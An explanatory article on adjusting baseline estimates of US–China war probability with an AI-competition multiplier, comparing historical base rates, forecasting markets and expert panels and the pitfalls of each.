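# Applying an AI risk multiplier to baseline estimates of US–China war

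## What it means to multiply a war estimate for AI

An AI risk multiplier is a number that adjusts an estimated probability of war to account for competition over artificial intelligence. An analyst starts with a probability of US–China war based on history or forecasts, judges how much AI competition raises or lowers it, and multiplies it by that factor. If the chance of war in the next ten years is 10% and AI competition makes war 1.5 times as likely, the adjusted estimate is 15%.

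The 15% estimate depends on the 10% baseline, the 1.5 multiplier, and the analyst's choice to multiply them, which is easy to overlook. Adding five percentage points to 10% would also give 15%, but the two methods give different results when the baseline changes. With a 2% baseline, multiplying gives 3% and adding gives 7%. Medical statisticians face the same choice when they report how a treatment changes a risk. *Choosing effect measures and computing estimates of effect* (Higgins, Li and Deeks, 2023) sorts the options into ratio measures and difference measures. An analyst who multiplies assumes that AI raises the risk of war in proportion to the existing risk. That is plausible if AI mostly aggravates existing disputes, such as the one over Taiwan, but much less plausible if AI gives the two countries a new reason to fight.

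### Terms

The baseline is the probability of war in a stated period before any adjustment for AI competition, here 10% over ten years. The multiplier is the factor by which AI competition raises or lowers the baseline. A multiplier of 1 means no effect, and a multiplier of 0.8 would lower the 10% baseline to 8%.

The yearly rate, which statisticians call a hazard rate, is the chance per year that war begins, given that it has not already begun. *Relative Risk Odds Ratio and Hazard Ratio* (2026) defines it exactly as the probability of an event between time *t* and time *t* + Δ*t*, divided by Δ*t*, as Δ*t* shrinks toward zero. A steady yearly rate of about 1.05% gives a 10% chance of war over ten years.

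Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. A 10% chance is 0.10 divided by 0.90, or odds of 1 to 9. (Multiplying the odds by 1.5, instead of the probability, gives a little over 14%.)

A risk ratio is the probability of war with some factor present divided by the probability with it absent. *U.S.-China Nuclear Escalation Risk* (Hu, Kamel and Story, 2025) provides an example for a nuclear exchange and a factor other than AI, based on two workshops with twenty subject experts and professional forecasters. The group's estimates put the chance of a US–China nuclear exchange by 2030 at 3.4% if the United States deploys nuclear weapons in the Indo-Pacific and 1.1% if it does not, a risk ratio of about 3.1. The group's overall estimate was 1.3%, and 3.4% is only about 2.6 times that, because the overall estimate already includes some chance of a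 deployment. A forecaster's 10% estimate for war probably includes some AI competition in the same way, so multiplying it by the full risk ratio would count part of the effect twice.

A pathway is a distinct chain of causes that could start a war. One of the pathways Hu and colleagues trace begins with a large military operation across the Taiwan Strait, leads to an American nuclear deployment, and ends in a nuclear exchange. They give the operation an 11% chance of happening by 2030.

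### Fixing the event, the countries and the period

The baseline depends heavily on what the analyst means by "war". The usual definition comes from the Correlates of War project, which catalogues wars since 1816. Sarkees's *The COW Typology of War* defines a war as sustained combat between organised armed forces with at least 1,000 battle-related deaths within twelve months. For a war between states, the project counts the combined military deaths of all the states involved. A state counts as a participant if it loses 100 people or has 1,000 armed personnel in active combat. So if China and the Philippines fought a war on this scale and a few thousand Americans joined the combat, the United States would count as a participant even if hardly any of them died.

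The Correlates of War Project's *Militarized Interstate Disputes (v5.0)* covers disputes short of war in which one state threatened, displayed or used force against another. *Militarized Interstate Disputes (MIDs)*, a Game Theory 101 lecture on the data, reports 2,586 disputes between 1816 and 2010. *Great power conflict*, a problem profile by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that the project's list of wars between states has 95 entries over roughly the same period, or about one war for every 27 disputes.

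Forecasts for the United States and China also differ in how severe a conflict must be to count. At the low end is Polymarket's betting market *US x China Military clash before 2027?*. Its rules include an exchange of gunfire or a ramming that holes a military ship, but exclude warning shots, scrapes and dents. *Will armed conflicts between the United States and the People's Republic of China...* (2021), on the prediction-pooling site Metaculus, covers fighting between the two countries that kills 100 or more people before 2050. MetaculusOutlooks and TomL (2021) posed a question about full-scale war on the same site, *Will there be a US-China war before 2035?*, which has a sister question for 2050. At the high end, Hu and colleagues count any nuclear use between the two countries, regardless of who starts it or which weapon is used.

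| Event | Deadline | Probability | Source and date of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military clash | Before 2027 | about 5% | Polymarket, May 2026 |
| At least 100 deaths | Before 2050 | 49% | Metaculus, November 2025 |
| War | Before 2050 | 15% | Sister question to MetaculusOutlooks and TomL, November 2025 |
| War | Before 2035 | 15% | MetaculusOutlooks and TomL, November 2025 |
| Nuclear exchange | By 2030 | 1.3% | Hu and colleagues, 2025 |

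Changing the event from 100 deaths to war, with the deadline held at 2050, cuts the probability from 49% to 15%. Different people answered the two questions, so the gap is rough, but it is far larger than the effect of a 1.5 multiplier, which is a reason to define the event before debating the multiplier.

The same development can also multiply the probabilities of different events by different amounts. In the model of Hu and colleagues, a successful Chinese seizure of Taiwan raises the probability of an American nuclear deployment tenfold, to 38% from 3.8% if China makes no attempt. It raises the probability of a nuclear exchange only to 2.0%, compared with 1.3% overall. There is no reason to expect AI to affect every event equally, so a multiplier argued for one event needs a separate argument before it is applied to another.

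The baseline should also cover only war between the United States and China, because a multiplier based on their race for AI shouldn't be applied to the risk of a war between, for example, China and India. 80,000 Hours gives a chance of about 30% that a great power war breaks out before 2050, but this includes any war of at least 1,000 battle deaths in a year with the United States, China, Russia or India on each side, which makes six possible pairs. (80,000 Hours considers "World War III" much less likely.) A commenter on *War between the US and China*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that the post had treated a forecast about war between any two of the ten largest military spenders, which make 45 pairs, as a US–China figure. The commenter put the chance of a serious US–China war by 2050 at 10–20%.

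A war estimate also depends on its end date. At a steady yearly rate, a 10% chance over ten years becomes 23% over twenty-five. If the end date is fixed, the period covered shrinks as time passes, which can hide a change in the yearly risk. 80,000 Hours quoted a Metaculus figure of 17% in June 2023 for a US–China war before 2035, and by November 2025 Metaculus showed 15%. The time left had fallen proportionally more, from about eleven and a half years to nine. If Metaculus pooled forecasts the same way for both figures, the implied yearly rate rose slightly, from 1.6% to 1.8%.

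Another pitfall is that the two 15% figures in the table are hard to reconcile. A war before 2035 is also a war before 2050, so equal probabilities would leave no chance of a first war starting in the fifteen years between, which probably nobody believes. The 2050 question had 60 forecasters and the 2035 question had 575, and the two groups probably didn't check their forecasts against each other.

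Metaculus (2025) also hosts *Five years after AGI, will there have been a World War III?*, where the forecast was 8% in October 2025. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds humans at most cognitive work. The question has no fixed end date, since its window would close in 2033 if AGI arrives in 2028 and in 2045 if it arrives in 2040. Comparing the 8% with a forecast for 2035 therefore requires an assumption about when AGI will arrive.

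### Why AI competition might change the risk

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) gives several reasons to put the multiplier above 1. A race speeds up the automation of warfare and leaves leaders less time to decide in a crisis. Outsiders cannot count AI as they count missiles or planes, so the two governments may judge the balance of power differently and both expect to win. A sudden jump in one country's AI could also make the other fear that it will never catch up, and such fears have led states to preventive war before. 80,000 Hours adds that a rival's AI might be able to track or disable a nuclear arsenal. But Rendall and colleagues note that AI could also lower the risk by helping to monitor arms control agreements and reducing the misperceptions that lead to war, and better warning would leave less room for false alarms.

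Specialists disagree even about the direction of the effect. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, includes several incompatible positions. Sarah Kreps thinks the danger lies in a long, murky period before AGI, when neither government knows what the other has, and concludes that faster and more open development could be safer. Miles Brundage thinks the danger is speed itself, because competitors cut corners. James Fearon argues that AI will not give either country a reliable way to destroy the other's nuclear forces in a first strike, so the main reason for restraint remains. Karl Mueller thinks much depends on what leaders believe, because a government that wrongly expects its rival to gain such a capability may still attack. Fearon's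 argument is therefore only partly reassuring, even if he is right about what AI can do. A multiplier below 1 is still defensible, and an analyst who starts from 1.5 has already assumed that AI makes war more likely.

These mechanisms also work at different stages. Shorter decision times matter mainly once a crisis has begun, so they affect escalation more than the chance of a clash. Taken at face value, the Metaculus figures for 2050 imply that about 31% of the futures with at least 100 deaths also contain a war (15% divided by 49%). If AI makes such clashes 1.2 times as likely and makes each one 1.5 times as likely to grow into war, the multiplier for war is 1.8, which raises its probability from 15% to 27%. If Fearon is right, the chance that a clash grows into a major war may hardly change, even as small clashes become more common.

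### Why analysts use the method

Much of the method's appeal is that it starts from a historical record, which constrains the estimate in a way that a vivid story about AI and war does not. 80,000 Hours begins with about two great power wars per century over the past 500 years, which gives a naive yearly rate of 2% and a chance of about 80% by 2100. It treats that as a starting point to revise for present conditions. Nuclear deterrence and eighty years without such a war lower the estimate, though a peace that long had a 20% chance of occurring even at a yearly risk of 2%.

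A multiplier also makes the adjustment for AI visible. If one analyst multiplies 10% by 3 and another multiplies 20% by 1.5, both report 30%, but they disagree about both the baseline risk and the effect of AI. Resolving the first disagreement takes better evidence about the history of US–China relations, while resolving the second takes better evidence about AI. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) makes a similar case for explicit numbers. It asked subject experts and skilled forecasters for probabilities of nuclear escalation, partly to measure how much they disagreed and find out why. The forecasters in Open Nuclear Network's *ONN Webinar Recap* give each probability a defined timeframe and a short rationale, and later score it against the outcome. An unexplained estimate is much harder to examine in these ways.

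An explicit baseline and multiplier can still be poor estimates. If the baseline could reasonably be from 5% to 15% and the multiplier from 0.8 to 2, the result ranges from 4% to 30%. An analyst who reports only a central estimate of 15% leaves out this range, which is most of what makes the exercise useful.

The analyst first defines the event, including the two countries and the end date, because a definition chosen after seeing the numbers is too easy to adjust to suit them. The next steps are to find a baseline for exactly that event, note how much AI competition it already includes, and choose a multiplier based on evidence relevant to the same event. Only then can the analyst multiply the two and check that the result doesn't exceed 100%. A multiplier of 3 raises a baseline of 1.3% to 3.9%, but it would raise 49% to 147%.

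The last step is to look for pathways to war that the baseline left out. Hu and colleagues built their model around a single route, American nuclear deployment, and they say it omits cyber operations, strikes on a country's leadership, unstable leaders and failures of early-warning systems. AI could plausibly affect all of these. If AI opened a separate route to war with a 2% chance, that risk would have to be added to the 15% estimate, bringing it to about 17%.

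## Baselines from the historical record of war

An analyst can get a baseline from history by counting past wars, dividing by the number of years, and projecting that yearly rate forward. Stephen Clare, who has written about great power war for 80,000 Hours, starts from the rate given earlier, about two great power wars a century, or 2% a year. He then estimates how far the peace since 1945 should lower it.

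### Clare's calculation

If the risk of war were 2% a year, the chance of 77 years of peace, as from 1945 to 2022, would be 21% (0.98^77). That is too high for the peace to be good evidence that the risk has changed, so Clare kept two hypotheses. The yearly risk is either still 2% ("constant risk") or fell by 80% after the Second World War, to 0.4% ("durable peace").

Clare first gave constant risk a weight of 65% and durable peace 35%, trying to ignore how long the peace had lasted. Bayes' rule then multiplies each weight by the chance that the hypothesis gave to what actually happened. Seventy-seven years of peace had a 21% chance under constant risk and a 73% chance under durable peace (0.996^77). The products are about 0.137 and 0.257, and rescaling them to sum to 1 leaves constant risk with 35% and durable peace with 65%. (That the two weights swap places is a coincidence.)

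The chance of a great power war over the next 77 years, to 2100, is 79% assuming constant risk and 27% assuming durable peace. The weighted average is 45%.

Clare also tried other starting weights. Putting 80% on constant risk raises the estimate to 55%, and putting 40% on it lowers the estimate to 35%. The estimate is even more sensitive to how much durable peace is assumed to have cut the yearly rate, and there is little evidence for a cut of 80% in particular. The same method would give 65% by 2100 if the cut were 50%, and 29% if it were 95%.

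The 80,000 Hours profile makes a small error with this result when it says that, if the probability is constant over time, 45% by 2100 implies 22% by 2050. A constant rate that produces 45% over 77 years is about 0.77% a year, which gives 19% over the 27 years to 2050. Running the two-hypothesis model directly to 2050 does give 21% or 22%, depending on whether 2050 itself counts, but the rate in that model isn't constant. It starts near 1%, the weighted average of 2% and 0.4%, and falls with each peaceful year, because each one shifts more weight to durable peace. The three-point difference hardly matters here, but when converting a long forecast into a short one, rerunning the model is more accurate than spreading the risk evenly.

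### Whether war has declined

Scholars have long disputed how much weight to give the view that the risk of war is constant. The best-known defender of this view is the political scientist Bear Braumoeller, whose book *Only the Dead* is summarised in the Mershon Center's *What's preventing the next world war?* (2019). Braumoeller looked at several ways in which war might have declined over 200 years and found no long-term fall in any of them, except that states started conflicts less often after the Cold War. Small wars also did not become less likely to turn into very large ones. Braumoeller estimates that if the world keeps fighting 50 wars a century, there is about a 13% chance of one in the next hundred years that kills over 1% of humanity in battle.

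In an interview for Popular Science's *Is War Really In Decline?*, Braumoeller said that too little time has passed since the world wars to rule out the old average of one or two big wars a century. Even at the higher rate, about 2% a year, the chance of having no big war stays above 5%, the usual threshold for statistical significance, for about 148 years.

*On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset 2019) restates tests, first published in 2018, that reach a similar conclusion. The tests use the 95 wars between states that the Correlates of War project lists for 1823–2003. Clauset calls a war large if it is in the deadliest quarter (at least 26,625 battle deaths). Large wars began about every 6.2 years from 1823 to 1939 and every 12.8 years from 1940 to 2003. To test whether chance could explain the difference, Clauset simulated histories that keep the year each war began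 but draw its size at random from the historical sizes. About 62% of these histories contained a 64-year stretch as peaceful as the one after 1940. The present pattern would have to last roughly another century before it could be distinguished from chance.

War sizes vary so much that a long quiet spell is weak evidence of a decline in war. The median war in this record killed about 8,000 people in battle, and the Second World War killed 16.6 million. But when a test can hardly detect a decline, its failure to find one gives little reason to believe there wasn't one. Spagat and van Weezel (2018) make this objection in *On the Decline of War* and point out that the same data would also fail to reject a hypothesis under which wars with more than five million battle deaths almost disappeared after 1945.

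Spagat and van Weezel also ran the test differently, measuring deaths relative to world population, moving the possible break from 1945 to 1950 and adding civil wars. With all three adjustments, they could reject the hypothesis of no change. Clauset objects to dividing by population because it assumes that a larger population in Canada would make a war in Yemen deadlier. Both results can be right, as Spagat and van Weezel say, because deaths per head can fall while the absolute sizes of wars follow the same pattern as before.

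A third approach is to have an algorithm look for breaks without giving it candidate dates. Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2019) did this with two datasets in *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*. They found changes around 1910 and 1950, on either side of the world wars, and others around the 1830s and 1994. This fits a long peace after 1950, but it also fits an unusually violent period from 1910 to 1950 followed by a return to more normal levels. *Combining Information Across Diverse Sources* (2026) still treats the existence and date of a break as open questions.

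A US–China baseline depends on how often wars start, whereas much of this argument is about how deadly they are. Researchers disagree less about frequency. Clauset finds that the gaps between wars fit a constant rate of about one new war every two years, and Spagat and van Weezel broadly accept that the rate has not fallen. But that rate covers wars between any two states, and great power wars are such a small share of the total that the rate of great power wars could have dropped by 80% without visibly changing it.

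### Nuclear weapons and trade

Counts of past wars cannot settle whether peace will last, so the argument for lasting peace depends on what has caused it. 80,000 Hours lists nuclear deterrence, the spread of democracy, growing trade and international institutions. The spread of democracy doesn't apply to the US and China, because the evidence is that democracies rarely fight each other, and China is not a democracy.

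Nuclear deterrence is the strongest candidate. *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (2013) tests the theory that wars are rarer when defence has the advantage, and finds mixed evidence. In the theory's favour, peace among the major powers has coincided with nuclear weapons, and states that share a border have fought far more often than states that don't. Both facts are reassuring about the United States and China, which are nuclear-armed and separated by an ocean. But the link between nuclear weapons and peace is only a correlation, from a single period in which much else changed. Clare also notes that nuclear-armed states still get into crises with each other, and that India and Pakistan fought a small war in 1999.

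Clare cites a 2003 study in which Bruce Russett and John Oneal estimated that growing US–China trade had cut the chance of conflict between the two countries by 27%. Applying that reduction to a yearly rate of 2% gives about 1.5%, far above the 0.4% yearly rate under durable peace. To reach 0.4%, nuclear weapons and other factors would have to cut the remaining risk by almost three-quarters.

Even the 27% may not apply to war, because studies of trade and peace often measure lesser disputes, which are more common and so easier to analyse. One theory holds that a state is less likely to attack a country whose allies it trades with heavily. The original test of this theory used disputes short of war. When Choi (2024) tested it on wars in *Can trade and security alliance help reduce interstate war?*, the effect disappeared.

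The argument for a lower rate is mostly about nuclear deterrence. That argument is plausible enough that a 2% baseline is probably too high for wars on the scale Clare's rate describes, but nobody has measured how much too high it is.

### What counts as a great power war

The rate of two wars a century is for "general wars". 80,000 Hours takes it from Braumoeller, who took it from counts by Jack Levy and Joshua Goldstein. Levy defines a general war as one that involves at least two-thirds of the great powers and kills more than 1,000 people in battle per million of population, and he finds ten in 500 years. The average across seven studies is lower, at 1.5 a century. At that rate, the chance of having no general war from 1945 to 2022 would rise from 21% to 31%.

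Clare's 2% helps inform the 80,000 Hours forecast, but it is based on general wars, a rarer and larger kind of war than the forecast requires. The forecast counts any war with at least 1,000 battle deaths in a year. A war over Taiwan that killed 20,000 American and Chinese troops would meet that threshold but would be far too small to count as a general war.

Levy also compiled a broader list, which Goldstein reprints in *Data Analysis 3*. It covers 119 wars fought by great powers between 1495 and 1975. Great powers fought on both sides in 64 of them, or about 13 a century. Only nine of the 64 began after 1815, a rate of between five and six a century. The last was the Korean War of 1950–53, in which American, British and French forces fought Chinese forces. Levy puts the great powers' battle deaths in that war at 955,000.

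The choice of list changes how surprising the long peace looks. Siverson and Ward (2002), in *The Long Peace*, quote Levy's calculation that, based on the previous five centuries, there was only a 0.5% chance of no war among the great powers between 1945 and 1989. This implies about 12 wars a century, close to the rate in the broad list. At two wars a century, the chance of 44 years of peace would have been 41%. An analyst who counts every great power war should start from a much higher historical rate, but should also be more confident that the rate has since fallen.

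Levy's 0.5% is also based on counting 1945–89 as a period without a great power war, although Levy's own list includes Korea. Siverson and Ward count the months that each pair of major powers spent fighting each other. They find 78 such months in 1,476 pair-years from 1816 to 1913 (a pair-year is one pair of major powers for one year), and 99 months in only 628 pair-years from 1947 to 2000, all of them in Korea. The share of time that major powers spent at war with each other was therefore about three times as large in the later period as in the earlier one, but it falls to zero if Korea is excluded.

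Some scholars exclude the Korean War, arguing that China was not yet a major power. The Correlates of War project does count China as one from about 1950, though the political scientist J. David Singer raised doubts. China's status matters a lot for a baseline about all great powers, but not for one about the United States and China, since the two countries fought each other either way. A better reason to exclude Korea is that China had no nuclear weapons until 1964, so the war is weak evidence about how two nuclear powers behave.

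The threshold of 1,000 deaths also doesn't indicate how large a war might become. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) examines yearly battle deaths in conflicts from 1946 to 2008. In any given year, a conflict's deaths were about as likely to rise tenfold as to fall to a tenth. Very large civil wars tended to subside, but wars between states did not. A limited US–China war could therefore grow into a general one, and an analyst who wants a baseline for the larger war needs to estimate that chance separately.

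### Laplace's rule and the US–China record

Another option is to use only the history of the United States and China, leaving out the other great powers. This record is too short to estimate the rate by dividing wars by years, since no wars in 77 years would imply a rate of zero. Laplace's rule of succession avoids this by adding two imaginary years to the record, one with a war and one without. After *s* wars in *n* years, the estimated chance of a war in the next year is (*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

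Over the 77 years since the founding of the People's Republic in 1949, counting the Korean War as a US–China war gives an annual probability of 2/79, or about 2.5%. Excluding it gives 1/79, or about 1.3%. At a steady rate, the chance of war over nine years is 21% with Korea and 11% without it. Counting the Korean War therefore has the same effect on the baseline as applying a multiplier of about 2.

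These estimates depend heavily on the imaginary war, which accounts for half of the 2.5% and all of the 1.3%. A common variant adds only half a year with war and half a year without, which lowers the estimates to 1.9% and 0.6%.

Laplace's rule can also mislead an analyst who has good reasons for narrowing the record. Someone who excludes Korea because China had no nuclear weapons should also exclude the years before 1964. That leaves about 62 years, all without a war, yet the estimate rises from 1.3% to 1.6%. With so few years, the result is best treated as a rough upper estimate for a pair that has not fought in the period, and the analyst should say which wars and years it includes.

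### From all great powers to one pair

Clare's 45% estimate covers a war between any great powers, so only part of it applies to a US–China baseline. Spread evenly to 2100, the estimate is equivalent to 0.77% a year. If war between the United States and China accounts for half of that risk, its chance is about 0.39% a year, or 3.4% over nine years. The Metaculus forecast for a war before 2035, a period of about the same length, was 15%.

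Giving half of the risk to the US and China is a judgement. Dividing the risk equally among the six pairs of countries that 80,000 Hours considers would give them 1.2% over nine years. Dividing it equally among the 21 pairs formed by the seven major powers on Siverson and Ward's list for 1991–2000 would give them 0.3%. Equal shares are surely too low for the two strongest countries, which also have a serious dispute over Taiwan. 80,000 Hours calls a war between them the most worrying possibility. But it also cites an analysis in which 88% of the wars from 1816 to 1980 began between neighbours, which is a reason to give more of the risk to pairs such as China and India.

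The shares can also add up to more than 100%, because one war can involve several pairs. Under Levy's definition, a general war involves at least two-thirds of the great powers, so a new one would probably include both the United States and China, whoever started it. If Clare's rate is taken literally as a rate of general wars, half may be too small a share for the US–China pair.

The counts in Siverson and Ward allow a check that doesn't require a share. Seven pairs of major powers went to war with each other between 1816 and 1913, and three did between 1947 and 2000. Dividing by the pair-years gives about 0.5% a year in both periods, or roughly 4% over nine years. This is close to the 3.4%, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because all three of the later pairs fought in the same war and the calculation leaves out 1914–46, the most violent years in the record.

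Clauset objects more generally that dividing by pairs assumes each pair is equally likely to fight and that pairs go to war independently, neither of which is true. The number of pairs also grows with the square of the number of countries, so the division can make war appear to decline as new states join the system. Dividing by pairs is therefore a serious problem when comparing centuries, but less of one when estimating a rough rate for one pair, as long as the analyst then adjusts for how that pair differs from the average.

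### Power transitions

Graham Allison's *Destined for War* uses a different reference class, cases in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one. Of its 16 cases, 12 (75%) ended in war. The rationale is that a fast-growing state cannot easily promise to respect today's bargain once it is stronger, so its rival may prefer to fight early. This class fits the US–China situation specifically, so forecasters don't have to guess the pair's share of a worldwide rate of war.

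However, the 75% cannot be compared directly with a ten-year forecast, because it is the chance of war per transition, and a transition can last for decades. Spread over 30 years, it implies about a 4.5% chance of war a year and a 34% chance over nine years. Spread over 50 years, it implies about 2.7% a year and a 22% chance over nine years.

The choice of cases is also open to dispute. 80,000 Hours notes that most other analyses find a smaller effect, and that the result depends on the data and the definition of a power transition. With only 16 cases, reclassifying two of the wars would lower the rate to 63%. Siverson and Ward complain that researchers tend to study wars and neglect comparable periods of peace. A list of transitions can have the same bias, because rivalries that ended quietly are easier to overlook. Most historical transitions also took place before nuclear weapons existed.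 Allison's figure is a reason to put this pair's risk above that of an average pair of great powers, but it is a poor baseline on its own.

### What to record

The table converts each approach into a chance of US–China war over nine years, at a steady rate.

| Historical record | Wars counted | Share for the pair | Yearly rate | Nine years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clare's weighted estimate | General wars | Half, by judgement | 0.39% | 3.4% |
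| Siverson and Ward's pair-years | Wars between major powers | Average pair | 0.5% | 4% |
| US–China since 1949, without Korea | None | All | 1.3% | 11% |
| US–China since 1949, with Korea | One | All | 2.5% | 21% |
| Allison's transitions, over 30 years | 12 in 16 cases | All | 4.5% | 34% |

The highest figure is ten times the lowest, a far wider range than most disagreements about AI would produce. The two lowest figures come from records of all the great powers, scaled down to a single pair. The others are closer to the US–China case, but they are based on one war at most or on a contested list. A historical baseline between 3% and 11% over nine years seems defensible. A higher one requires either treating the Korean War as a good guide to a war between nuclear powers or accepting Allison's cases with few changes.

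An analyst who uses any of these figures should state the source of the count, the period it covers, the definition of war and the share of the risk assigned to the US and China. Clare's estimate uses Levy's and Goldstein's counts of general wars, by way of Braumoeller. It covers roughly the past 500 years, with an adjustment for the peace from 1945 to 2022. It counts only wars that involve most of the great powers, and it assigns half the risk to the US and China, a share chosen by judgement. A reader who knows the definition can see that it doesn't match a limited war over Taiwan and can correct for the difference.

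The multiplier also depends on the period the baseline covers. A count of wars that ends in 2022 includes almost no competition over AI, so applying an AI multiplier to it carries little risk of double counting. The 75% rate in Allison's class already reflects the fear of falling behind a rising rival, so an analyst who starts from it should multiply only for what AI adds to that fear.

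## Baselines from forecasters, markets and expert panels

Forecasts of a US–China war are specific to those two countries and take account of recent events. But they disagree widely, and because the forecasters already know about the AI race, their estimates include some of the effect that the multiplier is supposed to add.

### The Metaculus forecast for 2035

The most obvious starting point is the Metaculus question by MetaculusOutlooks and TomL on a US–China war before 2035. It opened in October 2021 and will resolve on 1 January 2035. The forecast was 17% in June 2023, 9% in December 2024 (with 433 forecasters) and 15% in November 2025.

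The 9% implies a yearly rate of about 0.9%. By November 2025, eleven months later, the rate had almost doubled to 1.8%. That is a larger increase than a multiplier of 1.5 would produce. The 2025 tariff fight may explain some of it, but 142 more people also started forecasting on the question in that time, and they may have been more pessimistic than the earlier forecasters.

Forecasts on other Metaculus questions changed much less in 2025. In Metaculus' *Will there be active warfare between the United States and China before 2027?* (2020), the forecast fell from 4% in February to 2.5% in November, but less time remained, so the implied yearly rate hardly changed, at a little over 2%. Metaculus' forecast of at least 100 deaths in US–China conflict before 2050 rose from 44.5% in January to 49% by October, which raises the implied yearly rate by about a fifth. If forecasters in general had come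 to see war as twice as likely, these forecasts should have changed more.

An analyst working in December 2026 should look up the current forecast, since a year-old figure from a question this volatile could easily be several percentage points off. The spread is also useful. In December 2024, the page by MetaculusOutlooks and TomL gave a range of 5% to 20% around the pooled 9%.

### Four answers from one site

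The table converts four Metaculus forecasts from November 2025 into a chance of war over nine years, at a steady yearly rate.

| Question | Forecasters | Forecast | Over nine years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active warfare before 2027 | 294 | 2.5% | 19% |
| War before 2035 | 575 | 15% | 15% |
| War before 2050 | 60 | 15% | 6% |
| War before 2035, in a conditional question | 22 | 5% | 5% |

The 2050 forecast implies a much lower yearly rate of war than the 2035 forecast because it spreads the same 15% over 24 years. If the yearly rate behind the 2035 forecast continued to 2050, the chance of war by then would be 35%.

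The last row comes from *US-China war before 2035?* (will_aldred, 2024), which has two forecasts of the chance of war, one assuming that the United States says it will use nuclear weapons to defend Taiwan and one assuming that it doesn't. Both forecasts were about 5%. Since one of the two assumptions must hold, the overall chance of war should also be about 5%, but the forecast on the main question was three times that.

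The 15% forecast draws on the most forecasters, which is a good reason to prefer it. But several hundred forecasters can share the same mistake, and many of them may not have updated their forecasts for months. An analyst who uses the 15% figure should at least mention that forecasts on the same site also support an estimate of 5%.

### Thin markets and distant deadlines

Real-money markets should do better in principle because traders can profit by correcting wrong prices, but few people trade on a US–China war. On Polymarket, total trading on a military clash before 2027 had reached only about $112,000 in May 2026. The price was then between about 5% and 7%, and someone with a few thousand dollars could probably have moved it. In *Will the US and China be at war by July 4th?* on Manifold, a prediction site where people bet mostly with play money, 27 traders put the chance of war by 4 July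 2026 at 1.7%. No war came, but that outcome fits a true chance of 0.1% or 10% almost as well.

A distant deadline also weakens the incentive to correct a price. Suppose a market puts the chance of war over nine years at 15%, and a trader is certain there will be no war. The trader can pay 85 cents for a contract that returns a dollar after nine years without war, a gain of about 1.8% a year. Unless the market pays interest on deposits, a savings account could easily pay more, so the trader has little reason to bet and the market's estimate of the chance of war stays too high.

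Another bias works in the opposite direction and pushes the price down. People are less willing to bet on war because the bet pays out only if war happens, when the market may have closed and collecting the money may no longer be a priority. Nobody knows which bias is larger. Metaculus partly avoids both biases by awarding points instead of money, but forecasters on the 2035 question still have to wait years to learn whether they were right.

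Markets can be more informative just before a war starts. Overton and Pan (2026), in *Why Did Polymarket Trading Surge an Hour Before the Iran War Started?*, found a spike in bets on a war with Iran an hour before the American strikes began. Some traders may have known about the strikes in advance. Such knowledge makes the final price more accurate, but it arrives far too late to improve a nine-year baseline.

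### Different definitions of war

Forecasting questions also define war differently. In March 2023, 80,000 Hours listed a Metaculus question about the next war between any two of the ten largest military spenders. Two countries would count as at war if they formally declared it, if there were occupied territory and at least 250 casualties, or if the media described them as at war. The July market on Manifold required either a declared war or an active, sustained military conflict, and excluded minor skirmishes.

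If a naval battle killed 400 American and Chinese sailors before both governments backed down, news reports might well call it a war, which would be enough for the Metaculus question. It probably wouldn't satisfy the Manifold rule, because the fighting wouldn't have been sustained, and it would fall short of the 1,000 battle deaths that the Correlates of War project requires. An analyst should therefore record a question's resolution criteria alongside its probability.

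### Experts and markets on Taiwan

Expert surveys could provide a check on these forecasts, but 80,000 Hours calls expert predictions about major conflict surprisingly scarce. It mentions one survey, by the Project for the Study of the 21st Century, whose results were slightly more pessimistic than the Metaculus forecasts, and it warns against relying on them much. Surveys also often report the share of experts who expect a war, which is not the same as the chance of war. If 60% of experts think a war is more likely than not, the average of their probabilities could be well above or below 60%.

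The panel convened by Hu and colleagues gave probabilities, including 11% for a large military operation across the Taiwan Strait by 2030. Traders on Manifold have been far more pessimistic. The post *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* quotes Manifold prices of about 22% for an invasion by the end of 2027 and 37% for one before 2030. In Manifold's *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan before 2030?*, the price was 32% in March 2026, when the market had 959 traders, and 35% a month later.

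The traders' estimate is about three times the panel's, and the gap is wider per year. The panel's 11% covered about five years, or a little over 2% a year, while the traders' 35% covered less than four, or about 11% a year. The definitions don't explain the difference, since the traders were forecasting a full-scale invasion, which is, if anything, a stricter condition than the panel's large military operation. Choosing between the two sources therefore changes the estimate more than most AI multipliers would.

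The Manifold price is probably too high. Improve the News Foundation's *Metaculus*, a page that collects Metaculus forecasts, reports a 10% chance that China would attack or blockade Taiwan during 2026. The Manifold price implies a slightly higher yearly chance of a full-scale invasion alone. The panel has only twenty members, so a few changes of mind could shift its figure noticeably.

Turning a Taiwan forecast into a US–China baseline also requires the chance that the United States joins the fighting. The 1,260 forecasters on Metaculus' *If China invades Taiwan before 2035, will the US respond with military force?* (2022) put this at 65% in March 2025. Multiplying it by the Manifold price gives a 23% chance that China invades before 2030 and American forces respond. Using the panel's 11% instead, as if it were an invasion forecast, gives 7%.

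The 23% figure is hard to reconcile with a 15% chance of a US–China war before 2035. Even if Taiwan were the only possible cause of war and China never invaded after 2030, a 35% chance of invasion and a 15% chance of war would imply that fewer than half of invasions lead to a US–China war. That is possible if many American responses stay small. It seems more likely that the Manifold traders are too pessimistic, the Metaculus forecasters are too optimistic, or both.

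American officials' recent views have been closer to the panel's. In October 2026, The Straits Times' *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026) reported that US officials considered an invasion before 2028 unlikely. They cited military delays, which they linked partly to China's anti-corruption campaigns, and Beijing's hope for a favourable result in Taiwan's 2028 election. They thought China might consider force afterwards if the pro-independence Democratic Progressive Party won again. If they are right, the risk is lower than average until 2028 and may then rise sharply, so an analyst who spreads a forecast evenly over the years will assign too much risk to the period before 2028 and too little to the period after.

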